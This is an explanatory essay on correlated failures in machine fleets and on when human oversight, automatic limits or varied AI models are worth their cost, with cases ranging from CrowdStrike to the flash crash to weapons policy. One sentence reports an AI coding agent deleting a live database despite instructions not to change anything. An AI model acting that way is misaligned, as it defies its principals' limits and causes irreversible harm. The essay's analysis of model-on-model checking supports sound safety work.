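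No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general problem-solving skills and letting them control the process by hand for a short time each shift. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Chandra and colleagues studied five serious airline accidents and conclude that experienced crews made sound, timely decisions, while time pressure and a heavy workload made it harder to respond well.

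Noticing a failure prevents harm only if someone acts on it. From 1999, a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed false shortfalls at branches of the UK Post Office. Many of the people who ran the branches said that no money was missing, but they had no power to correct the records. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 of them. Managers were more willing to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the program was wrong. Petrov received no reward for being right, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. Some laws now require that a supervisor have the authority to stop a machine, but this will help only if the organisation also accepts that some stops will be unnecessary.

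The last requirement is a manageable workload. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, saw so many meaningless error messages that they got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, retold the story in Military Times in March 2026 and called a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions a "design failure". That description fits many such jobs, but it goes too far if approval limits the damage from a repeated error.

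Suppose an office worker must review 500 actions by AI agents in an eight-hour day, and one in 10,000 is seriously wrong. The worker has less than a minute for each action and will see a serious error about once in 20 working days. After approving thousands of harmless actions, they will probably approve the harmful one too. If the agents asked only about the ten riskiest actions each day, the worker would have 48 minutes for each, but would never see a harmful action that the agents had classified as safe.

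A workload that is reasonable on ordinary days can also become impossible when many machines fail at once, as Waymo's remote workers found during the San Francisco blackout.

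## Could varied machines and automatic safeguards do the same job?

A fleet causes a disaster when its units have the same fault, meet the same trigger at about the same time, and can all do harm before anything stops them. Engineers can address each condition without adding a human operator. They can vary the software so that fewer units have the fault, install changes on a few units first, and set limits that no unit can exceed. An automatic limit takes effect within milliseconds, whereas a human supervisor may be bored, out of practice, short of time or too ready to trust the machine.

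Correlated failure shows that a system needs independent checks, but the checks don't have to be people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI models that write, defend and test software, treats this as the strongest objection to the usual case for human oversight. Each of the main alternatives to human checks deals with a different kind of shared failure.

| Safeguard | Shared failure it can prevent | What can still get through |
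|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar computers | A fault in one design of hardware or software | Wrong requirements, or false data that reaches every computer |
| Combining several models | Errors that only a minority of the models make | Errors that most of the models make |
| Staged release | A bad update that causes trouble soon after installation | A fault that needs a rare input or a particular date |
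| Automatic limit or pause | A long series of harmful actions, or a chain reaction | The first harmful action, and any harm below the limit |
| Safe default state | Units carrying on after they detect a fault | Faults they don't detect, and harm from many units stopping at once |

### Dissimilar computers

The Airbus A320 has five computers that move its elevators, ailerons and spoilers. They come in two designs, which have different manufacturers and processors. Each computer has two channels with different software, one to move the control surfaces and one to check the result. If the channels disagree by more than a set amount, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. If all five fail, the pilots can still move the rudder and the horizontal tail through mechanical links.

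Varied machines protect against a fault in one processor or program, but not against a mistake in the design requirements. The Airbus A330 that pitched down on Qantas flight 72 had flight control computers of two designs. But its three primary computers all used the same method of filtering out false sensor readings, and that method could let some through.

Different designs also have to work together, which creates new ways to fail. The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same software and a fifth running a backup program from another company. NASA called off the first launch attempt in April 1981 because the backup could not synchronise with the other four. The cause was a timing error that had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started.

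### Combining AI models

Buying several AI models and taking a majority vote is much cheaper than designing several flight computers. Ghanem describes two experiments from 2026 that tested majority voting on programs written by AI. For one of them, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models. A vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, or roughly a third. In the original experiment, where people wrote the programs, voting had cut failures to less than a fifteenth. The two sets of programs differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the AI-written ones shared more of their failures.

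Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

Another option is to have one model check another's work. Ghanem proposes a measure of how independent such a checker is:

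Coincident-failure ratio = share of the first model's faults that the checker misses ÷ share of other faults that it misses

Suppose a model writes a serious fault into 5 percent of its programs. A checker misses 10 percent of the faults that researchers plant in test programs, but 40 percent of the model's faults. Then 2 percent of programs go into use with a fault, instead of the 0.5 percent that the test results would suggest. The ratio of the two miss rates is 4, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that the checker was independent of the model.

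Having a different developer is weak evidence that a checker is independent, since models from different developers share many errors. AI judges also tend to score their own writing, and that of similar models, more highly. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring the ratio for each pair, and again after every update.

A conventional program can be a more independent checker than another model. For example, some tools stop a program when it reads the wrong part of the computer's memory. Such a tool follows fixed rules, so it doesn't have a language model's habits, but it finds only the kinds of fault its makers had in mind. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong.

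### Two employers and one algorithm

Variety usually requires somebody to use a system that is not the best available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that variety can still be worthwhile. In its model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

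In a small example, three candidates would be worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm. In one version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. With a factor of 2.2, the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives a firm's average gain from hiring.

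| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | $12,415 | $12,271 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $12,815 | $12,388 |

A firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it, and each ends up $27 worse off than if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, but when one firm's recruiter makes this mistake, the other firm may still hire them. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4 percent of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 percent if both use recruiters.

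This loss occurs without any unusual event to trigger it, so the firms might never notice it. It is also small, about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples and about 0.2 percent in another. If the algorithm were much more accurate, with a factor of 3, each firm would gain about $13,077 and sharing it would be better for both. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect at all. The result therefore shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is the most accurate one, but not that it usually does.

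### A defence of shared algorithms

Raghavan later joined the philosopher Brian Hedden in defending shared algorithms against several common objections. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) first addresses the worry that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten. Someone who narrowly misses the first job on a shared ranking is next in line for the second.

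In a simulation by Elliot Kim and colleagues, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview when employers used language models. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview often does little good for someone who doesn't get the job. If the number of jobs is fixed, those missed interviews need not leave more people unemployed.

They take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms bring more information to a decision. In response, they propose combining the algorithms into one. They simulated firms that each estimated the value of 1,000 candidates with some random error. Firms hired worse candidates when they all relied on one estimate than when each made its own. The firms did best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, because each decision then drew on all the information.

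Another objection is that a shared algorithm may give up on a good option too early. If everyone uses the same restaurant app and the first few people to try a good new restaurant have a bad meal, the app may stop recommending it. If people used different apps, some might still discover that the restaurant is good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better of two options more often than one group that shares all its information. But in their hiring simulations, a combined algorithm again did about as well as separate ones on this measure, and it made better hiring decisions overall.

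Combining algorithms is not always practical. To average the views of every recruiter in an industry, somebody would have to collect them, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A combined algorithm is also a single system. Averaging cancels out errors that vary between its parts, but a bug in the averaging software would affect every user at once.

The main argument also depends on the number of jobs being fixed. If an algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job. Software that wrongly releases the brakes on one car doesn't make any other car brake better, and a thousand cars can fail as easily as one. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and their argument doesn't settle whether a fleet of identical machines is safe.

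### Training models to fail on different cases

A company that wants varied models may have only one dataset to train them on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study when several models trained on the same data can avoid all failing on the same case, and find that this depends on why the models fail.

Training usually involves random choices, such as the numbers a model starts with. If a model fails because of an unlucky choice, training it again with new random numbers gives another chance of getting the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for training methods that are stable in a particular sense: if the random numbers stay the same but a new sample of data replaces the old one, the answer rarely changes. Failures then depend mainly on the random numbers. For most samples of data:

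P(all k models fail on a case) ≤ (2q + √s)^k

Here q, which must be below one half, is the chance that one model fails on the case, and s is the largest chance that a new sample changes the answer. If q is 0.05 and s is 0.0025, then for at least 95 percent of samples, the chance that three models all fail is at most 0.15³, or about 0.3 percent.

Training more models with new random numbers does not help if the necessary information is missing from the data. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain condition. A random sample of 10,000 patients has a 37 percent chance of including nobody with it, and every model trained on that sample may misdiagnose the condition. The sample would need about 46,000 patients to cut that chance to 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that some problems cannot be solved without extra data of this kind, however many models a company trains.

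Another method is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. In some settings, two models, each trained on half the data, fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails. Each model may be less accurate, so this suits tasks that can tolerate one model failing but not both. But splitting doesn't fill gaps in the original data, so if a robotaxi company has driven only in Phoenix, neither half will contain much snow.

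### The CrowdStrike update

Even a fleet with identical software is safer if its owner doesn't change every unit at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting cyberattacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers belonged to airlines and other organisations that ran critical services.

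According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the installed software supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Earlier updates and the company's tests had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never needed to look at it. A separate program that checked updates before release was also built to expect 21 items, so it passed the faulty file.

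CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many crashed again whenever someone restarted them. To fix a computer, staff had to start it in a restricted mode and delete the update file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. They had to do this by hand on every machine unless they could automate it. About 99 percent of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

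CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of Falcon in stages. According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, it tried them first on its own computers and then on those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was a file of detection rules rather than a new version, so it skipped these stages. The company now sends such files to a small group first and checks for trouble before each wider release. If it had started with one in 1,000 of the affected computers, only about 8,500 would have crashed.

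This fault was easy to catch because it appeared almost immediately. Suppose instead that a fault crashes one computer in 10,000 each day. A one-day trial on 1,000 computers has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but after a full release it would crash 850 of 8.5 million computers every day. A fault triggered by a particular date could pass every stage and then affect all the computers at once. Staging also delays security updates, leaving the computers updated last exposed for longer to the attack that the update should stop.

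Human approval would probably not have prevented the crash. Anyone asked to approve the update would have seen that it had passed its checks, and the missing item was hard to notice without running the file. Variety between companies helped, since computers that didn't run Falcon kept working. But an airline with Falcon on every check-in desk didn't benefit from a competitor using a different product.

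### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down that day, fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which contains the official findings of two US financial regulators, describes how a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs began buying contracts and reselling them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

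CME Group (2010), which runs the market for these contracts, disputes how much the fund contributed, noting that it made less than 5 percent of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME had an interest in defending its market and customers, but its figure is compatible with the official account, since a small seller can trigger selling by others.

At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, CME's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Investors often leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The safeguard pauses trading when such a chain is about to start. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but nothing could be bought or sold. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

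CME credits the pause with the recovery. One event can't prove this, because buyers might have come back anyway. Individual shares, which had no such pause, provide some support for CME's view. Some kept falling for several minutes after the E-mini had started to recover, and a few traded at a penny. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

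A person could hardly have done the job of the automatic pause. The steep part of the fall lasted only a few minutes, and months later investigators and CME still disagreed about its cause. The pause didn't require anyone to know the cause. A simple loss limit could also have helped Knight Capital. Its faulty servers lost about $10 million a minute, so an automatic stop at a loss of $20 million would have ended the trading after about two minutes instead of 45.

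Limits are especially useful for irreversible actions. Ghanem describes an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to change anything. The agent's maker responded by automatically separating test data from live data, improving recovery and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent that cannot reach a database cannot delete it, even if it ignores its instructions.

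### When the safeguard is the shared cause

In January 2016, China introduced automatic trading halts for its whole stock market. A 5 percent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the scheme the next day.

The halts may have made the falls worse. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to show how prices can become more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. Investors who fear they will soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell now, and they all have it at the same time because everyone knows the threshold. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao find that the halts failed to stabilise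 the market and increased speculation.

Many separate halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that a study by the SEC, the US financial regulator, attributed part of the disorder to trading rules and opening procedures.

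Safe default states have a similar weakness. When core software reads memory it shouldn't, Windows stops the computer to avoid damaging data. That is sensible for one computer, and stopping may be sensible for one robotaxi that loses its connection, but it caused chaos when 8.5 million computers stopped together. Reverting to the last working file would have been a better default for Falcon. Designers therefore need to ask what happens if every unit enters its safe state on the same day.

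### Compared with adding a person

A second machine can be a better checker than a person. For example, a model from another developer might miss 30 percent of a machine's failures, while a tired supervisor might miss 60 percent. The model also costs less and can check every case.

The comparison changes if an attacker has designed the input to fool AI models. The second model might then miss 90 percent of the failures, while the supervisor might still miss 60 percent. Ghanem cites experiments with altered images that reliably fooled image-recognition software. The images affected people only when they had very little time to look, and even then much less than they affected the software. This is evidence that people and machines have different blind spots in vision, but not that a person would be better than a model at spotting a forged invoice, which is designed to fool people.

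People are also useful when the written requirements are wrong. Every automatic check compares a system with a rule, and the people the system serves have to decide whether the rule is what they want. Ghanem concludes that people should control the requirements and be able to halt the system from outside, but neither role involves approving each action. The halt must not depend on the software it is meant to stop, or one fault could disable both.

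People can also deal with failures that no designer planned for. After the CrowdStrike update, no automatic repair could reach a computer that crashed before it connected to the network, so staff went from desk to desk deleting the faulty file. In the meantime, staff at some airports in India wrote boarding passes by hand. An organisation can fall back on people this way only if it still employs enough of them and they still know how to do the work.

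## When is a human decision worth its cost, and where is one required?

Human decisions take time and money, and a person who does a job or checks a machine will sometimes get wrong what the machine would have got right. If the machine is more accurate on average, the main reason to use a human is to protect against rare failures of all the machines at once. Whether that protection is worth the cost depends on how often such failures would happen and how bad they would be.

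### A break-even calculation

Suppose 1,000 people each do a task once a day and fail independently 1 percent of the time, so they average ten failures a day. Suppose 1,000 machines doing the same work fail 0.1 percent of the time and average one failure a day, but a tenth of their failures come from a shared cause that makes all 1,000 fail on the same day. The chance of that on any given day is a tenth of 0.1 percent, or one in 10,000, which is about once in 27 years.

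Replacing the machines with people adds nine failures a day and removes the one-in-10,000 chance of total failure. The machines' average of one failure a day already counts the 1,000 single failures that make up a total failure. People are therefore preferable only if failing together does enough extra harm, H, measured in single failures:

H × 0.0001 > 9, so H > 90,000

If each failure kills one person, a total failure would kill 1,000 people in a day, and would have to do further harm as bad as 90,000 more deaths. Overwhelmed hospitals could make 1,000 deaths in one day worse than 1,000 deaths spread over three years, but hardly 91 times worse. The harm could be that great if the failure started a war.

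The same reasoning gives a general formula for the break-even point:

H = N(h − m) ÷ (s − c)

N is the number of units, h is the failure rate of people, and m is the failure rate of machines. The chance that all the machines fail together is s, and the chance that all the people fail together is c, which was zero in the example. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra harm needed to favour people, in single failures |
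|---|---|
| No change | 90,000 |
| People fail 0.2 percent of the time | 10,000 |
| Half of the machines' failures are shared | 18,000 |
| Total failure is ten times as likely, scattered failures unchanged | 8,100 |
| Scattered machine failures are ten times rarer, total failure unchanged | about 98,000 |
| All machine failures are ten times rarer | 990,000 |
| One in 200 human failures is part of a failure by everyone | 180,000 |
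| One in 100 human failures is part of a failure by everyone | No amount is enough |

The last row shows that if just 1 percent of human failures are fully shared, people all fail at once as often as the machines do, which removes the case for using people.

Replacing machines with people is also the most expensive way to use human judgment. An employer can instead keep the machines and have people approve what they do. Suppose approval prevents half of all total failures but no single ones, and its wages and delays cost as much as one failure a day. Approval is then worthwhile if H exceeds 19,000, a much lower threshold than the 90,000 for replacing the machines, because the employer keeps most of the benefit of their accuracy. But if the reviewers also reverse 2 percent of the machines' right decisions, they add about 20 failures a day, and the threshold rises to about 420,000.

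### What testing cannot show

In ten days, the fleet should have about nine scattered failures, enough for a rough estimate of how common they are. But it would have to run for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a total failure to give 95 percent confidence that the chance of such a failure is below one in 10,000 a day.

A larger fleet may not shorten the wait for a first failure. If the trigger is a date, a storm or a bad update, it reaches every machine at once, so each day is a single trial however many machines are running. More machines help only if the trigger reaches them at different times, because the owner may then see the first failure and fix the fault before the whole fleet fails.

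The much stricter targets for airliners make such testing impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail in a test of one copy, or 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies.

Engineers also can't get round this by testing each part of a system and multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with a voter that outputs the majority answer. Two of the programs fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they assumed the programs failed independently, they would estimate the system's chance of failure at about three in 10 billion per hour, when it is more than 300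 times as high.

A good record supports a more modest claim than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Evidence from earlier projects helps only a little. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, similar reasoning gives an eleven-in-twelve chance that the next one will.

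Fixing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

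Such strict targets are reasonable because the risk adds up across a fleet. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Simulation partly solves this problem. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system makes only one decision a day and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes about 16 months. Computers have become far faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that fast simulation makes much longer tests possible, but they say the main doubt then becomes whether the test itself can be trusted. That doubt is especially serious for shared failures, because a simulation contains the situations its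 designers thought of. Testing of the F-22, for example, did not reveal what its software would do at the date line.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by testing. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend building critical systems with few interacting parts so that analysts can work out how they behave. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are much easier to check than a national air traffic network. Where there isn't enough evidence, they think the choice is between doing without the system and accepting a less strict target, at least at first. They regard the second option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

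Uncertainty is not automatically a reason to keep human workers. If the owners of the imaginary fleet waited for 82 years of evidence before replacing theirs, those workers would make about 270,000 more errors in that time than the machines would have.

### The case against waiting for people

In the best-known argument of this kind about weapons, the roboticist Ronald Arkin says that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot first because hesitation can be fatal, but a robot can hold its fire and risk being destroyed. It doesn't act out of anger or revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

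Arkin points to how badly people sometimes behave in war. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians. Arkin does not claim that autonomous weapons can already do better. He has supported a moratorium on them until they can at least match human conduct, but he opposes a permanent ban because they might save lives.

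The survey shows room for improvement, but it doesn't show that machines would achieve it. It also casts some doubt on whether human errors are independent, since soldiers in the same unit can share contempt for civilians or anger over a friend's death. Such feelings would not weaken a rule in a weapon's software. But if the software failed to recognise one way of surrendering, every weapon that ran it would make the same mistake, including those in units whose soldiers would have held their fire.

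Delay can also kill people. An untreated stroke destroys nearly two million brain cells a minute, and a missile may arrive before anyone has approved an interception. Robotaxis already crash less often than human drivers, so keeping them off the roads until somebody can rule out every shared fault would mean more injuries.

Critics of automation reply that some outcomes cannot be undone, and that the harm from a nuclear war cannot be averaged over the peaceful years that would have followed. This is a good reason to set H very high, but it favours people only if they are less likely than the machines to cause the irreversible outcome, which means that s must still be larger than c in the formula.

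### Nuclear weapons, conventional weapons and medicine

A person can approve each action, supervise a machine that acts by itself, or decide whether and where to deploy it. Approval slows down every action, while supervision adds delay only when somebody intervenes. A decision about deployment can take months without delaying anything in an emergency, but it cannot stop a fault that nobody knows about yet.

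Nuclear launch is the clearest case for requiring human approval. Suppose an automatic system had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of launching on a false alarm, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year. Officers who rejected nine in ten false alarms would save 9,000 of those lives a year on average, far more than their wages could save if spent on anything else. No test could show that the true chance was much smaller, because that would take thousands of years of realistic crises.

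Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the opposing argument in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019), writing that new missiles could leave a president too little time to respond and that the United States should consider an automated system with responses chosen in advance. An enemy certain of retaliation might be less likely to attack. But a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it does not have to decide within minutes and gains little from automatic launch. If two rivals automated their responses, a false alarm on one side could trigger both sides' weapons.

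With conventional weapons, the best role for a human operator depends on how much time there is to decide and how much harm a weapon can do before someone stops it. It makes sense for the operator to approve each target when attacking a building that will still be there in an hour. On a ship under missile attack, it is more realistic for the operator to supervise the defences, with automatic limits on what they may shoot at.

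In some accidents, neither approval nor supervision would have helped. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that a timing error in Patriot's software grew as the system ran, so a battery that had been on too long tracked missiles badly. Any battery left running long enough could have had the same problem. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

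An operator asked to approve an interception at Dhahran could not have hit a missile that the system had lost. The human decisions that mattered came earlier, when people chose how urgently to install the fix and what to tell the crews. Ding traces several other military accidents to the same source, contractors hearing too little from the people who use their software. Such accidents are a reason to spend some of the money for human judgment on development and deployment.

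Medicine can use all three roles, sometimes for the same patient. An implanted defibrillator must shock a failing heart within seconds, so it acts without approval and doctors check its records later. Software that detects a possible stroke on a scan can alert the specialist team automatically, since a false alarm wastes only some of their time. A doctor should still take the time to approve a clot-dissolving drug, because it can cause fatal bleeding.

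The standard for a medical machine also depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, especially if it can operate where a surgeon cannot. A robot's failures would usually harm one patient at a time, but a shared fault could affect every hospital on the same day. Hospitals can limit the damage from such a fault by keeping surgeons in practice and not updating every robot at once.

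### Rules on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political, had no means of verification, and did not specify how many people should be involved or what information they should have. That year, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

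The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Being "involved" could mean anything from approving each attack to approving a weapon's purchase. Correlated failure is not the stated reason for any of these commitments.

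### US rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. Some defences that people supervise, such as those protecting bases and ships from sudden attack, are exempt from this review.

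The directive also calls for realistic testing and for weapons that stop or request instructions if they cannot stay within set time and area limits. It lists software errors and cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure, and either could affect many weapons at once. But it does not treat simultaneous failure as a separate reason for human control, and it sets no limit on how many weapons may run the same software.

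### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A drone that needs approval for each target therefore falls outside the definition. For weapons that meet the definition, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and measures against automation bias.

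The draft's practical limits are similar to Scharre's list of what determines damage potential. Under the draft, countries should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself. These measures reduce the harm from each weapon, but the draft does not mention weapons failing together. If 1,000 weapons may each make three attacks, a shared fault could still cause 3,000 wrong attacks.

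The expert group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs. Russia said that each country should decide what form human control takes. Like Arkin, it also claimed that such weapons could greatly reduce harm. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to human control do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

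The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and asks for a further ban on those that target people. It would also restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. These restrictions would make shared errors less deadly without requiring a person to approve each attack.

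The ICRC's reasons include protecting civilians and surrendering soldiers and the risk that armed groups will acquire the weapons. Its demand for predictable effects and reliable target selection partly addresses correlated failure, but a weapon can pass every reliability test and still share a rare fault with the rest of its fleet.

On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on firm rules, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States and Russia are among those that consider existing law sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March. For now, the agreement sets a deadline for drafting but creates no new duty to keep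 a person in the loop.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits, but the Act does not cover military uses. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, notice signs of malfunction, disregard its output and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisations that use a system to give supervisors the necessary training and authority.

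Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires human supervision rather than approval of each decision. It comes closest to requiring approval for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for police and border authorities. Two checkers who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, so the second adds less protection than if their errors were independent.

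These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law covers, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does not mention correlated failure. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models come closer to addressing it, because the Act defines systemic risk to include harm that can spread widely through the products built on a model. Those rules put duties on the model's developer but do not require a human supervisor. The US policy on manual controls in nuclear plants is unusual in requiring a human safeguard expressly because computers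 can fail together.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected of them.

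He also argues that the policies can do harm by legitimising systems that nobody should use. A promise of human review may persuade officials to adopt an algorithm they worry is unreliable or unfair. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review this justification. This moves the most important human decision from individual cases to the choice of whether to deploy the algorithm.

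Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but would keep human supervisors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, taking responsibility or treating those affected with dignity. A supervisor who is bad at spotting mistakes may still be good at one of these, so the law should state the supervisor's purpose. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that supervisors may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes checks such as group decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons.

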